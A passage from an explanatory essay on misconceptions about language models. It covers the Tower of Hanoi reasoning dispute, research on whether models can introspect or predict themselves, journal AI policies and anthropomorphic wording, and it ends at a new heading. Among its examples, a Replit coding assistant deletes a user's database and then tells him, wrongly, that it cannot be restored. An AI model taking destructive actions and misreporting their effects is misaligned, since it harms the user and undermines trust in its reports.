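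The puzzle at the centre of the dispute was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to transfer the whole stack to the third peg. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they all have to move again on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

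M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three disks need 7 moves, and 15 disks need 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767. The method for 15 is the same as for three, and the sentence before the formula contains nearly all of it. But the test required the complete list of moves. The table assumes ten tokens per move, which is only a rough guess, and shows how likely a flawless list would be if the model got each move right with a fixed probability:

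| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Flawless at 99.9% per move | Flawless at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% | 4% |

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so on this estimate no model could have listed the solution for 15 disks, however well it reasoned. A model that averaged one mistake per 1,000 moves would almost certainly fail at 12 disks, though few people would say it didn't understand the puzzle. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, says that tests like this must be able to "distinguish reasoning from typing".

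The critics found a plainer mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing. In it, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the starting positions have no solution. These had six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the models had scored zero for not solving them.

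### What survived the criticism

When Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, they dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They explained that River Crossing becomes a different kind of puzzle when it needs a bigger boat. Even 12 disks may be too many, because the prompt asked for the full list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, which would take about 82,000 tokens by the estimate above.

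Their main result doesn't depend on those cases. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves fits easily within the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) ran its own Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main constraint.

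Small errors that add up don't fully explain the failures either. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) models compounding errors in these puzzles, but it considers how many moves are available at each step and how local their effects are, as well as the length of the solution. A constant error rate fits Apple's data badly. A model that went wrong about once in 40 moves would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12. In River Crossing with only three pairs, it went wrong after about four of the 11 moves required. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples in training.

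Randomness in choosing tokens did not cause the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with sampling but none with greedy decoding. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help either. Critics suggested that models already knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi, so the team repeated the experiment with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers and got much the same result. This is probably the paper's most informative finding, because it separates knowing a procedure from carrying it out.

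The comparison with ordinary models also holds. Models without long written reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, with fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on hard ones.

Another finding withstood criticism, but its meaning is unclear. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens to spare. Shojaee and colleagues call this a decline in "reasoning effort" and suspect a fundamental limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* suggest that the models somehow detect that they won't be able to finish. Kambhampati and colleagues reject the premise that the length of the text measures effort.

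The claim of a fundamental barrier to reasoning has the least support. The experiments tested a few models from early 2025 on four puzzles, and the thresholds reveal little about later models. Shojaee and colleagues also didn't let the models run code, arguing that a mathematics teacher who sets an integral isn't looking for the answer, which software could supply. That is fair in a test of what a model can do unaided. But a short program can print all 32,767 moves for 15 disks, and a model that writes this program correctly has stated the general method, even if it couldn't list the moves itself.

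## "The model can explain its own workings"

Many people ask a chatbot about itself and take the reply as inside information. In March 2023 the researcher Kate Crawford posted a screenshot in which Google's new chatbot, Bard, listed Gmail among the sources of its training data. The claim was alarming because it implied that Google had trained a language model on private email. Google replied that it had not trained Bard on Gmail and that Bard makes mistakes. In his blog series *Misconceptions about large language models*, Willison used the case to warn against asking these systems about themselves, which he called a common mistake.

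People were still making this mistake in 2025. That July, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a business database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin and told him the data could not be restored. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. In August, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok gave users several different reasons, some of which were quoted in news reports. Musk said the suspension was just an error and that Grok didn't know why it had happened.

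### Where the statements come from

A model answers a question about itself the way it answers any other question, by computing next-token distributions from the prompt. Its training text was mostly written before it existed and describes people, other AI systems and fictional robots. In late 2024 DeepSeek-V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT, probably because the web contains so many ChatGPT replies. Developers can prevent this by training a model on its own name or stating the name in the system prompt.

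A model's explanation of itself can also draw on the conversation. Someone who asks Grok why X suspended it has already told it about the suspension, and a reason is the most likely continuation of a "why" question. When Bard named Gmail as a training source, it had no list of sources to consult, because training changes the weights without recording where each text came from, but Gmail was a plausible guess for a Google product.

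So a correct statement about the model need not come from any kind of self-observation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to. He proposes four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness:

- The description is accurate.
- It depends causally on the internal state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
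- That influence runs through the model's internal computation. A model that works out its state by rereading its own earlier output doesn't qualify.
- The model has registered the fact about its state internally before it puts it into words, so an urge to write "love" that happens to complete the sentence "I am thinking about love" doesn't count.

The statement about being a transformer meets the first condition but not the second.

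### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known example of a model misdescribing its own computation comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

This mismatch is unsurprising given how models are trained. The web is full of explanations of how to carry the one, so a model that learns to predict text learns to write them. It also learns to predict correct sums, which it can do by any internal method that works, so the two skills can develop separately. Nobody had described the model's two paths before the researchers found them, so the model couldn't have learned to describe them by imitation.

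A single sum can't show how often a model's explanations of its own workings are wrong. The question "How did you get that?" is also slightly ambiguous, since it can be a request to justify an answer. A schoolchild who remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 might also reply with the method taught in class.

### Predicting its own answers

If a model has access to its own internal states, it should be able to say things about itself that another model can't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by having models predict their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model to complete "Early in 1931, the", and it wrote "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, they asked it what the second character of its answer to that prompt would be, and it had to reply without written reasoning. The correct reply is "i".

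Untrained models were poor at this, about as good as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder's team therefore trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, and did the reverse for GPT-4o. If models learn about themselves only from examples, the two should predict Llama about equally well. These were the results on types of task that were not in the training examples:

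| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model had an advantage in predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on answers from a different model. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction, yet its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

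Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally compute "Fuji" and then pick out the second letter, "u". This would give it an advantage over other models in predicting its own answer, because it has the weights that produce that answer. But doing the task and adding one more step is a much more modest ability than observing how it does the task.

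The negative results fit this explanation. Models couldn't predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and a model can't compute a whole story before its first token. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. This kind of self-knowledge would be more useful to users than a prediction of an answer's second character, which they can find out by asking for the answer.

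*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model can merely because the two differ in training data or in what they learn easily. The study tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where the probabilities a model gives to sentences directly measure what it has learned. It compared these probabilities with the model's answers when asked, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical. The answers were often correct, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than one would expect from a second, nearly identical model, so the study found no privileged access.

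This is a stricter comparison than Llama against GPT-4o. The result doesn't contradict Binder's main result, because Song's team didn't train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models were also poor at this before training. The title of Song's paper is too general for an experiment on two linguistic tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary training doesn't teach models to predict themselves, but that developers can train them to do so to some extent for short answers.

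### Planted concepts

Lindsey tested self-report more directly by changing a model's hidden states and asking it about the change. To get a list of numbers for a concept such as "dust", he recorded the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told Claude that researchers could plant "thoughts" in its network, added the "dust" numbers to its hidden states and asked whether it detected anything. The prompt was the same with or without the added numbers, so Claude couldn't get the answer by reading it.

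An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, which tied for best among the models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials with no injected thought, it never claimed to detect one.

In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often produced text about the concept that ignored the question, and very strong ones produced gibberish. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

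A model's "no" is weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose 100 of 200 trials contain an injection, and the model reports 20 of them with no false alarms. It answers "no" in the other 180 trials, and 80 of those answers are wrong.

To check whether any disturbance makes the model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". Its answers didn't change. An injected concept might also make the model more likely to mention that concept, and claiming a detection is one way to do so. He therefore also told the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.

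In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's side of the conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude called it an accident. When he also added the numbers for "bread" to the hidden states before that word, Claude said it had meant to say it and gave a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on earlier hidden states, not just on whether the word suited the text. This shows that a self-report can be wrong even when an internal state helped cause it, because Lindsey had written the word both times.

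Lindsey stresses that the model usually fails and that the mechanism could be shallow. The experiment verified only that Claude detected the concept and named it correctly. Claude also wrote that one concept felt like a light turning on in a dark room, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether that description is accurate. Lindsey didn't show directly that his fourth condition holds.

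### Replications and easier explanations

Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar effects in open models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model answered that nothing had been injected, although its hidden states contained signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

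The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts the researchers had planted. With this kind of prompting, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, compared with log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits for perfect identification, so it was probably detecting more than a general disturbance. But because the document affected the model's answers, a model's default denial is weak evidence about what it can detect, and users should expect answers about introspection to vary with what else is in the prompt.

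Other studies found less evidence of introspection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Hahami and others in which injections did bias models towards "yes", and work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected a disturbance but couldn't reliably identify its content. To avoid the bias towards "yes", Hahami's team had asked models which of several sentences the researchers had disturbed. Rubin's team used nine sentences, so a random guess would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the hidden state at the last token.

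| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model could have reached 89.6% accuracy by learning to report an obvious trace left by the disturbance, without any broader ability to examine its own computation. The probe shows how obvious that trace is, since it was right 37.2% of the time even when the network's weights were random. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer.

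As with other probes, being able to read a trace doesn't show that the model uses it, and Rubin and colleagues say that their results don't rule out introspection. Locating a disturbance is also easier than naming a concept, so the objection applies only in part to Lindsey's experiment. The two abilities seem to develop at different times. OLMo could locate disturbances after pretraining alone, whereas Lindsey's base models had no net success because they so often reported injections when there were none. According to Rubin's team, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) found that yes-or-no detection emerges during preference training.

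### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers asked a broader question, namely which parts of a hidden state a model can report at all. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they looked for directions in the hidden states that make a particular word more likely now or later in the text. For each layer they measured how a small change in a hidden state h changes the final hidden states at the same and later positions. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts, which gives a table of numbers J. The words that a hidden state is disposed to produce are then the most probable ones in

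lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the set of weights that turns a final hidden state into token scores, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The averaging matters because it favours words the model could produce in many contexts over those tied to a single prompt. The researchers call the tool the J-lens, and the states that one can build from a few of its directions the J-space.

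When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. They replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", and Claude answered "Rugby". To test whether changing any part of a concept's representation would have the same effect, they split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

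They also repeated the injected-thought test. The model named the planted concept in most trials, far more often than in Lindsey's study, but they measured its answer at the point where it had to name a concept, so it didn't first have to detect one. When they planted nothing and began the model's response with a claim that it had detected a concept, its most likely answer was "elephant". That word had already appeared in the J-lens while the model was reading the question, so even this false report reflected something in the hidden states, though not an injected concept.

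The link with reporting is partly built in, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, because the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on words. This doesn't guarantee that the model also uses those directions for other tasks. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, gives an example in which the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6.

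In another experiment in the summary, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude said the passage was in French when asked, but continued it in fluent Spanish. Identifying the language and continuing the passage relied on different representations, and a user who asked would have got a sincere-sounding but wrong description of what the model was doing.

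This suggests why the model wrongly explains how it adds 36 and 59. The two paths may belong to the automatic processing that it can't put into words, which would leave it only the textbook account to give. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) make a similar suggestion in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic commissioned, but add that the evidence is still thin. Dehaene and Naccache, both neuroscientists, compare the model's wrong explanation with choice blindness in people. In choice blindness experiments, participants pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph. Many then explain why they chose the face they had actually rejected.

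In the same set of commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the earlier work on Othello, reports that he replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. This is the best evidence so far that the finding isn't peculiar to Claude. He expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, partly because it can represent only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Anthropic overstates the finding when it writes in its summary that Claude will tell you what is in its J-space if you ask what it's thinking about. The paper shows that J-space contents can drive a report, but not that reports are complete or usually right.

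### Consciousness

Gurnee's team took the idea of a "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness developed by Bernard Baars and later Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux. On this theory, the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, remarks that headlines claimed Anthropic had found consciousness.

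Many people were already open to the idea that ChatGPT has experiences. In a survey of 300 US residents that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, 67% saw at least some possibility of this, and people who used ChatGPT more rated the possibility higher. The 67% includes everyone who answered above the lowest point on a scale from 1 to 100, so it doesn't show how many believed that ChatGPT is conscious. In a 2025 study by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and others, the median estimate of the probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024 was 5% among the US public and 1% among AI researchers.

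How others present the technology also affects these beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 470 people rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who first watched a short video presenting the models as companions gave an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. A video about next-word prediction did not lower the ratings.

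Philosophers distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Phenomenal consciousness means there is something it feels like to be in a state. Gurnee's experiments are relevant to access consciousness, and Anthropic states that the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences.

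Whether the J-space findings are evidence of phenomenal consciousness depends on a dispute that no experiment on Claude can resolve. Dehaene and Naccache hold that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, so they take the J-space as a serious sign of consciousness. Even so, they list differences from the human case, including the lack of a body and of lasting memories of past conversations. In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues point out that scientists developed the theory to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people. It could therefore leave out conditions that every human brain meets and no language model does, such as being made of living cells. They also doubt that the evidence so far shows a unified workspace, but they think it modestly raises the probability of phenomenal consciousness, about which they remain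 highly uncertain.

What a model says about its feelings is weak evidence of whether it has any. Its training text is full of people describing their experiences, and later training can teach it to claim or deny feelings, so it could give either answer whether or not it feels anything. When Gurnee's team suppressed the J-space, Claude's description of what it was like to be itself became flatter and more mechanical, and so did its description of what somebody else was experiencing in an imagined scene. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, including other people's.

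### What a user can infer

How far to trust a model's statement depends on whether the model could have had access to the fact. It has no internal access to the list of texts in its training data, a company's plans or why a website suspended its account. If it gets these right, the information came from training text, the prompt or a search, and the user should check it against the developer's documentation.

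When a model is asked about something it did earlier in the same conversation, such as deleting a database, the commands are usually still in its prompt, so it can read them and list them accurately. Its explanation of why it ran them is a hypothesis, which a developer can test by running the task again without the supposed cause. In a new conversation, the model no longer has even the earlier hidden states, and it can only guess unless the product supplies a record.

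If a model gives varied reasons when asked repeatedly, as Grok did, most of them must be wrong or incomplete. But a reason it gives ten times may also be wrong, because the model may only be repeating what is common in its training text. Claude, for example, could presumably describe carrying the 1 every time someone asks how it added 36 and 59.

The experiments on planted concepts and the J-space justify taking some of a model's reports about itself seriously, particularly short ones about a concept that is active at the time. But they don't give an ordinary user a way to tell an accurate report from an invented one, because the researchers could check the answers only by controlling the model's hidden states.

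## Journal rules and research papers that misdescribe language models

A mistaken belief about language models can do more harm once an institution writes it into a rule. Most leading scientific journals now have policies on tools such as ChatGPT, and some describe the technology to justify their rules. Lin examined the policies of the publisher Sage, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA), and found traces of five of the six misconceptions he lists. Some of the sentences he criticises are true as worded, but they can still do harm if they lead to a bad rule, so each passage has to be read with the rule it supports.

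### Three passages

APS (2023) warns authors that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible". ChatGPT's made-up title for Kalai's dissertation is this kind of error. Lin reads the warning as a version of "just autocomplete" and objects that it sets statistical text against science and ignores search, tools and checking. But the warning describes only what models can do, and it appears next to warnings about false content and invented citations. The accompanying rule that authors must verify whatever a model generates is sound whether or not the model searched the web. Lin would also ask which prompts and decoding settings produced the text, but an author doesn't need that information to check a reference.

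APS also warns that a model "may have reproduced substantial text from other sources", and Sage has a similar sentence. This is also true, as the *Harry Potter* passages in Llama 3.1 70B show. Lin objects to the emphasis, which he thinks encourages people to picture a lookup table and overlook uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments, which he says are more common. That is plausible, though he gives no figures.

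Lin's table leaves out a requirement that is a better example of lookup thinking. APS asks authors to list the sources behind their text and references, including any that a language model supplied, and Sage's *Assistive and Generative AI Guidelines for Authors* ask for much the same. An author can list the pages a product retrieved from the web, but no such list exists for text that came from the model's weights. The author can still look for works that support that text, which is good practice and may be all that APS means. But an author who takes the rule literally might ask the model for its sources, and the model could invent them.

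The third passage, on confidentiality, is APA's statement that the organisation that runs a generative AI system "will likely have access to" whatever people enter. Lin objects that this lumps together systems that store, log and reuse data in very different ways. The sentence is still defensible as worded, because if a university runs a model on its own servers, the university is the organisation with access. But it omits how long the organisation keeps the text and whether it trains models on it. Sage goes further in its guidelines, telling authors that any information they share with tools like ChatGPT "is collected for business purposes". That can't be true of every such tool, since a model running on the author's own laptop need not send anything to anyone.

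Lin's criticism is also stronger on two shorter passages. APS writes that some models are trained only on content from before a particular date "and therefore present an incomplete picture". Every model's training data end at some date, but a product that searches the web can still give a current answer, so the conclusion doesn't follow. APS and Sage also state that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin objects to a journal policy that settles this question for all tasks at once. He doesn't call the claim false, since he himself believes that current models lack human-like understanding. The claim is also unnecessary, because known errors are reason enough to have a person check the text.

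### A rule about where the text goes

The confidentiality rules are where vague descriptions do the most damage. APS and Sage forbid editors to share information about submissions with generative AI tools. This bans a model that runs on the editor's own computer, although the manuscript never leaves it. It doesn't cover an online file converter that contains no AI but uploads the whole manuscript to an unknown company. A rule that named the data flow could read:

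> Do not upload any part of a manuscript or review to an online service other than the journal's own unless the authors permit it or the journal has confirmed that the operator deletes the text after processing it, lets nobody read it and does not train models on it. This applies whether or not the service uses AI, but not to software that runs on your own computer and sends nothing elsewhere.

This version is more work for the journal, which has to check each service's terms, and a flat ban is easier to remember. This version also leaves open whether a model may write a referee's report. APS and Sage also forbid that, but the concern there is expert judgement, so model-written reports need a separate rule that would also cover models running on a laptop.

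Some organisations already have rules closer to this. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells editors and reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI systems "where confidentiality cannot be assured" unless the authors give explicit permission. This is the right condition, but the committee doesn't say what would satisfy it. The American Physical Society bars "unrestricted AI tools" from processing peer review material, according to Knowledgespeak.

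### Assistive, generative or neither

Disclosure rules have a similar problem. Sage distinguishes "assistive" tools, which improve an author's own text and need no disclosure, from "generative" ones such as ChatGPT, which produce content. But people also use ChatGPT to correct grammar, so it is more useful to distinguish between tasks than between tools. APS, whose journals Sage publishes, asks authors to state any use of language models in the manuscript. *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing*, a preprint on the same three sets of policies, notes that they differ on whether routine AI copyediting needs disclosure. It proposes sorting uses by how much they contribute to the scientific record and how much they risk confidentiality.

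APS's editors also disagree about disclosure. In APS Observer's *AI Revolution or Revulsion?*, June Gruber wants authors to disclose every use of AI, including proofreading, while Rachael Jack doubts that AI needs a new disclosure system. Nicholas Eaton, who edits *Clinical Psychological Science*, complains of rules that "do not map onto how these systems actually function". He compares asking whether authors used AI to asking whether they used software. Under his new policy, authors archive the AI outputs that shaped their work and include prompts only when they help to interpret the outputs. Readers can then inspect the outputs, but each is only one sample, and unless the author also reports how many others the model produced, readers can't tell whether it was typical or the best of 20.

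Lin quotes the policies as they stood on 1 April 2026, and the wording may have changed since. The APS sentences were already in the December 2023 version. Other journals revise faster. On 10 April, Reiter and Berinsky (2026) announced in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* that the *American Journal of Political Science* wanted authors to describe the specific tasks for which they had used AI. The journal published its *Revised AJPS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy for Authors and Reviewers* (2026) four months later, explaining that both the technology and the norms for using it are changing rapidly.

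### What 5,114 journals can show

These rules may not affect what authors do. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which *PNAS* published in 2026, collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, about 70% had a policy, with 3,556 requiring authors to disclose AI use, 27 prohibiting it and two allowing it without disclosure. The researchers found no policy for the other 1,529.

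He and Bu then used statistical patterns in wording to estimate how much AI-generated text the abstracts of 5.2 million papers contained. Such estimates work for large groups of papers but not for single ones. The share rose steeply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could search, only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate was rising, and reached 0.43% in early 2025.

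The true number of disclosures is probably higher, because the search covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections, and some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form. He and Bu's figures give little support to their suggestion that policies may be encouraging some researchers to be more open. Two thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals with a policy, but 70% of journals had one, so the result is roughly what one would expect if policies made no difference.

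He and Bu recorded only whether a journal had a policy, not how well it was written, so their study can't show whether the policies failed because they describe the technology badly, or whether better wording would succeed. They also couldn't distinguish light polishing from text that a model wrote outright, so they couldn't tell whether authors were breaking a particular rule.

The rise in AI-assisted writing isn't clear evidence that authors are breaking journal rules. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing, and permission shouldn't reduce use. He and Bu also didn't know when each policy took effect. A journal that adopted one in late 2024 would count as having a policy, although most of its papers in the study came earlier. They acknowledge that their results therefore don't necessarily mean the policies are ineffective, which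 is a much more cautious conclusion than the one in their title.

Authors may also have reasons for not disclosing AI use that rewording the rules wouldn't remove. He and Bu mention the fear that editors and reviewers will think less of a paper if its authors admit to using AI. To find out whether wording matters, someone would have to compare journals that rewrote their rules on known dates with similar journals that didn't, and count disclosures wherever authors make them.

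### Humanlike wording in papers and headlines

Researchers who write about language models also choose words that can mislead. In Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, the aim was to measure how often they write about technology as if it were a person. The method relies on pronouns, since English normally uses "he" or "she" for people and "it" for things. Software hides the name of the technology in a sentence, and RoBERTa, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, gives a probability for each pronoun in the gap. The sentence's score is

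A = ln(P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

If the human pronouns have a total probability of 0.3 in "___ struggles with long sentences" and the non-human ones 0.1, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means both kinds are equally likely. Most sentences about technology score far lower. The average in a random sample was −3.28, which corresponds to a non-human pronoun being about 27 times as likely as a human one.

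Cheng's team scored about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and 55,000 in computational linguistics. Average scores rose over the years in both collections (correlations with year of 0.54 and 0.63), and papers about language models scored higher than others. Two of the researchers judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores, and the sentences they considered humanlike were significantly more likely to score above average.

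But the score measures wording rather than belief, so a rising average doesn't show that more researchers hold misconceptions. A news sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think" scores high, while one crediting DeepMind with AI models that can mimic human cognition scores low. Another high-scoring sentence describes a system that "must decide" whether to accept a computing job, which is ordinary engineering language and probably misleads nobody.

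*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extended the measurements with a simpler count, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above 0. This share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, but it can also rise because abstracts mention models more often. If each sentence about a model had a 10% chance of scoring above 0, going from four such sentences per abstract to five would raise the share from 34% to 41%, enough to account for the whole increase.

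Cheng and colleagues also scored 13,719 news headlines, with their opening lines, from articles that cited the papers. These used more humanlike language than the abstracts, even when the team looked only at papers that the news had cited. Lin summarises this as news coverage amplifying researchers' language, which goes further than the evidence. The study compares averages for two kinds of writing, and headlines have to be short and lively whatever their subject. It doesn't test whether a humanlike abstract leads to a more humanlike headline than a plain one does. Headline scores also didn't rise significantly over the period, although the news sample was small. Lin does cite later research that found that the media shifted towards danger and humanlike framing after ChatGPT's release.

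Cheng's team advise authors to write that a model's "performance is poor" rather than that it "struggles". This wording avoids suggesting that the model has feelings, and experiments can test whether it changes what readers believe. But readers still can't tell whether the poor result came from a model, a product or a person using one.

### Two trials of diagnosis

Lin uses two clinical trials to show why this matters. In the first, by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors diagnosed written cases using either conventional resources alone or conventional resources and GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources alone.

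The headlines "GPT-4 doesn't help doctors" and "GPT-4 beats doctors" would both fit this trial's results. They describe different systems, because the first is about a doctor who may consult a chatbot and the second is about a chatbot used without a doctor. Even the second system includes more than the model, since somebody has to write the prompt.

Everett and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring method but changed how clinicians and AI worked together. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then synthesized the two assessments. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Lin concludes that the workflow changed while the model stayed the same.

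His account doesn't establish the first half of that sentence. He names GPT-4 for the first trial but no model for the second, and OpenAI has released several versions under the name "GPT-4". If the second trial used a newer model, part of the larger gain could come from that. The instructions to the model must also have differed, since in the second trial it had to write a synthesis. The participants were different too. Each trial compares its own groups fairly, but nobody randomly assigned clinicians to the old workflow or the new one. Doing so, with the same version of the model in both groups, would isolate the effect of the workflow.

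The second trial is still good evidence that this combination of model, instructions and procedure helped clinicians with written cases. If a report names all three, including the exact version of the model, other researchers can change one and keep the others the same. Psychological Science, an APS journal, has a similar requirement in a call for papers on language models, with articles due by March 2027. Authors must make their whole procedure reproducible, and where a language model is part of a technical workflow, the journal won't accept work based on "black box commercial offerings". This makes studies easier to repeat but rules out workflows built on many of the products people use.

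## What corrections do to people's trust and reliance

Cheng and colleagues advise researchers not to write that a model "struggles". People who give such advice hope that accurate descriptions will give readers accurate beliefs, and that these beliefs will lead them to use chatbots more sensibly. Most studies test only one of these two steps. People also mean several things by "trust".

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a model, for example on a scale from "no trust at all" to "trust a lot". Reliance is how often they act on the model's answers, and over-reliance is acting on wrong ones. Trust is calibrated if it is higher where the model is more often right.

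Researchers can't tell from the rate of reliance alone whether people's trust is calibrated. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ana accepts every answer. Ben has read that chatbots make things up, so he rejects 20 answers at random. His rate of reliance, 80%, matches the chatbot's accuracy, but about 16 of the 20 answers he rejected were right. To measure calibration, researchers have to compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. Both rates are 100% for Ana and about 80% for Ben. With perfect calibration, they would be 100% and 0%.

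### Accepting right and wrong advice

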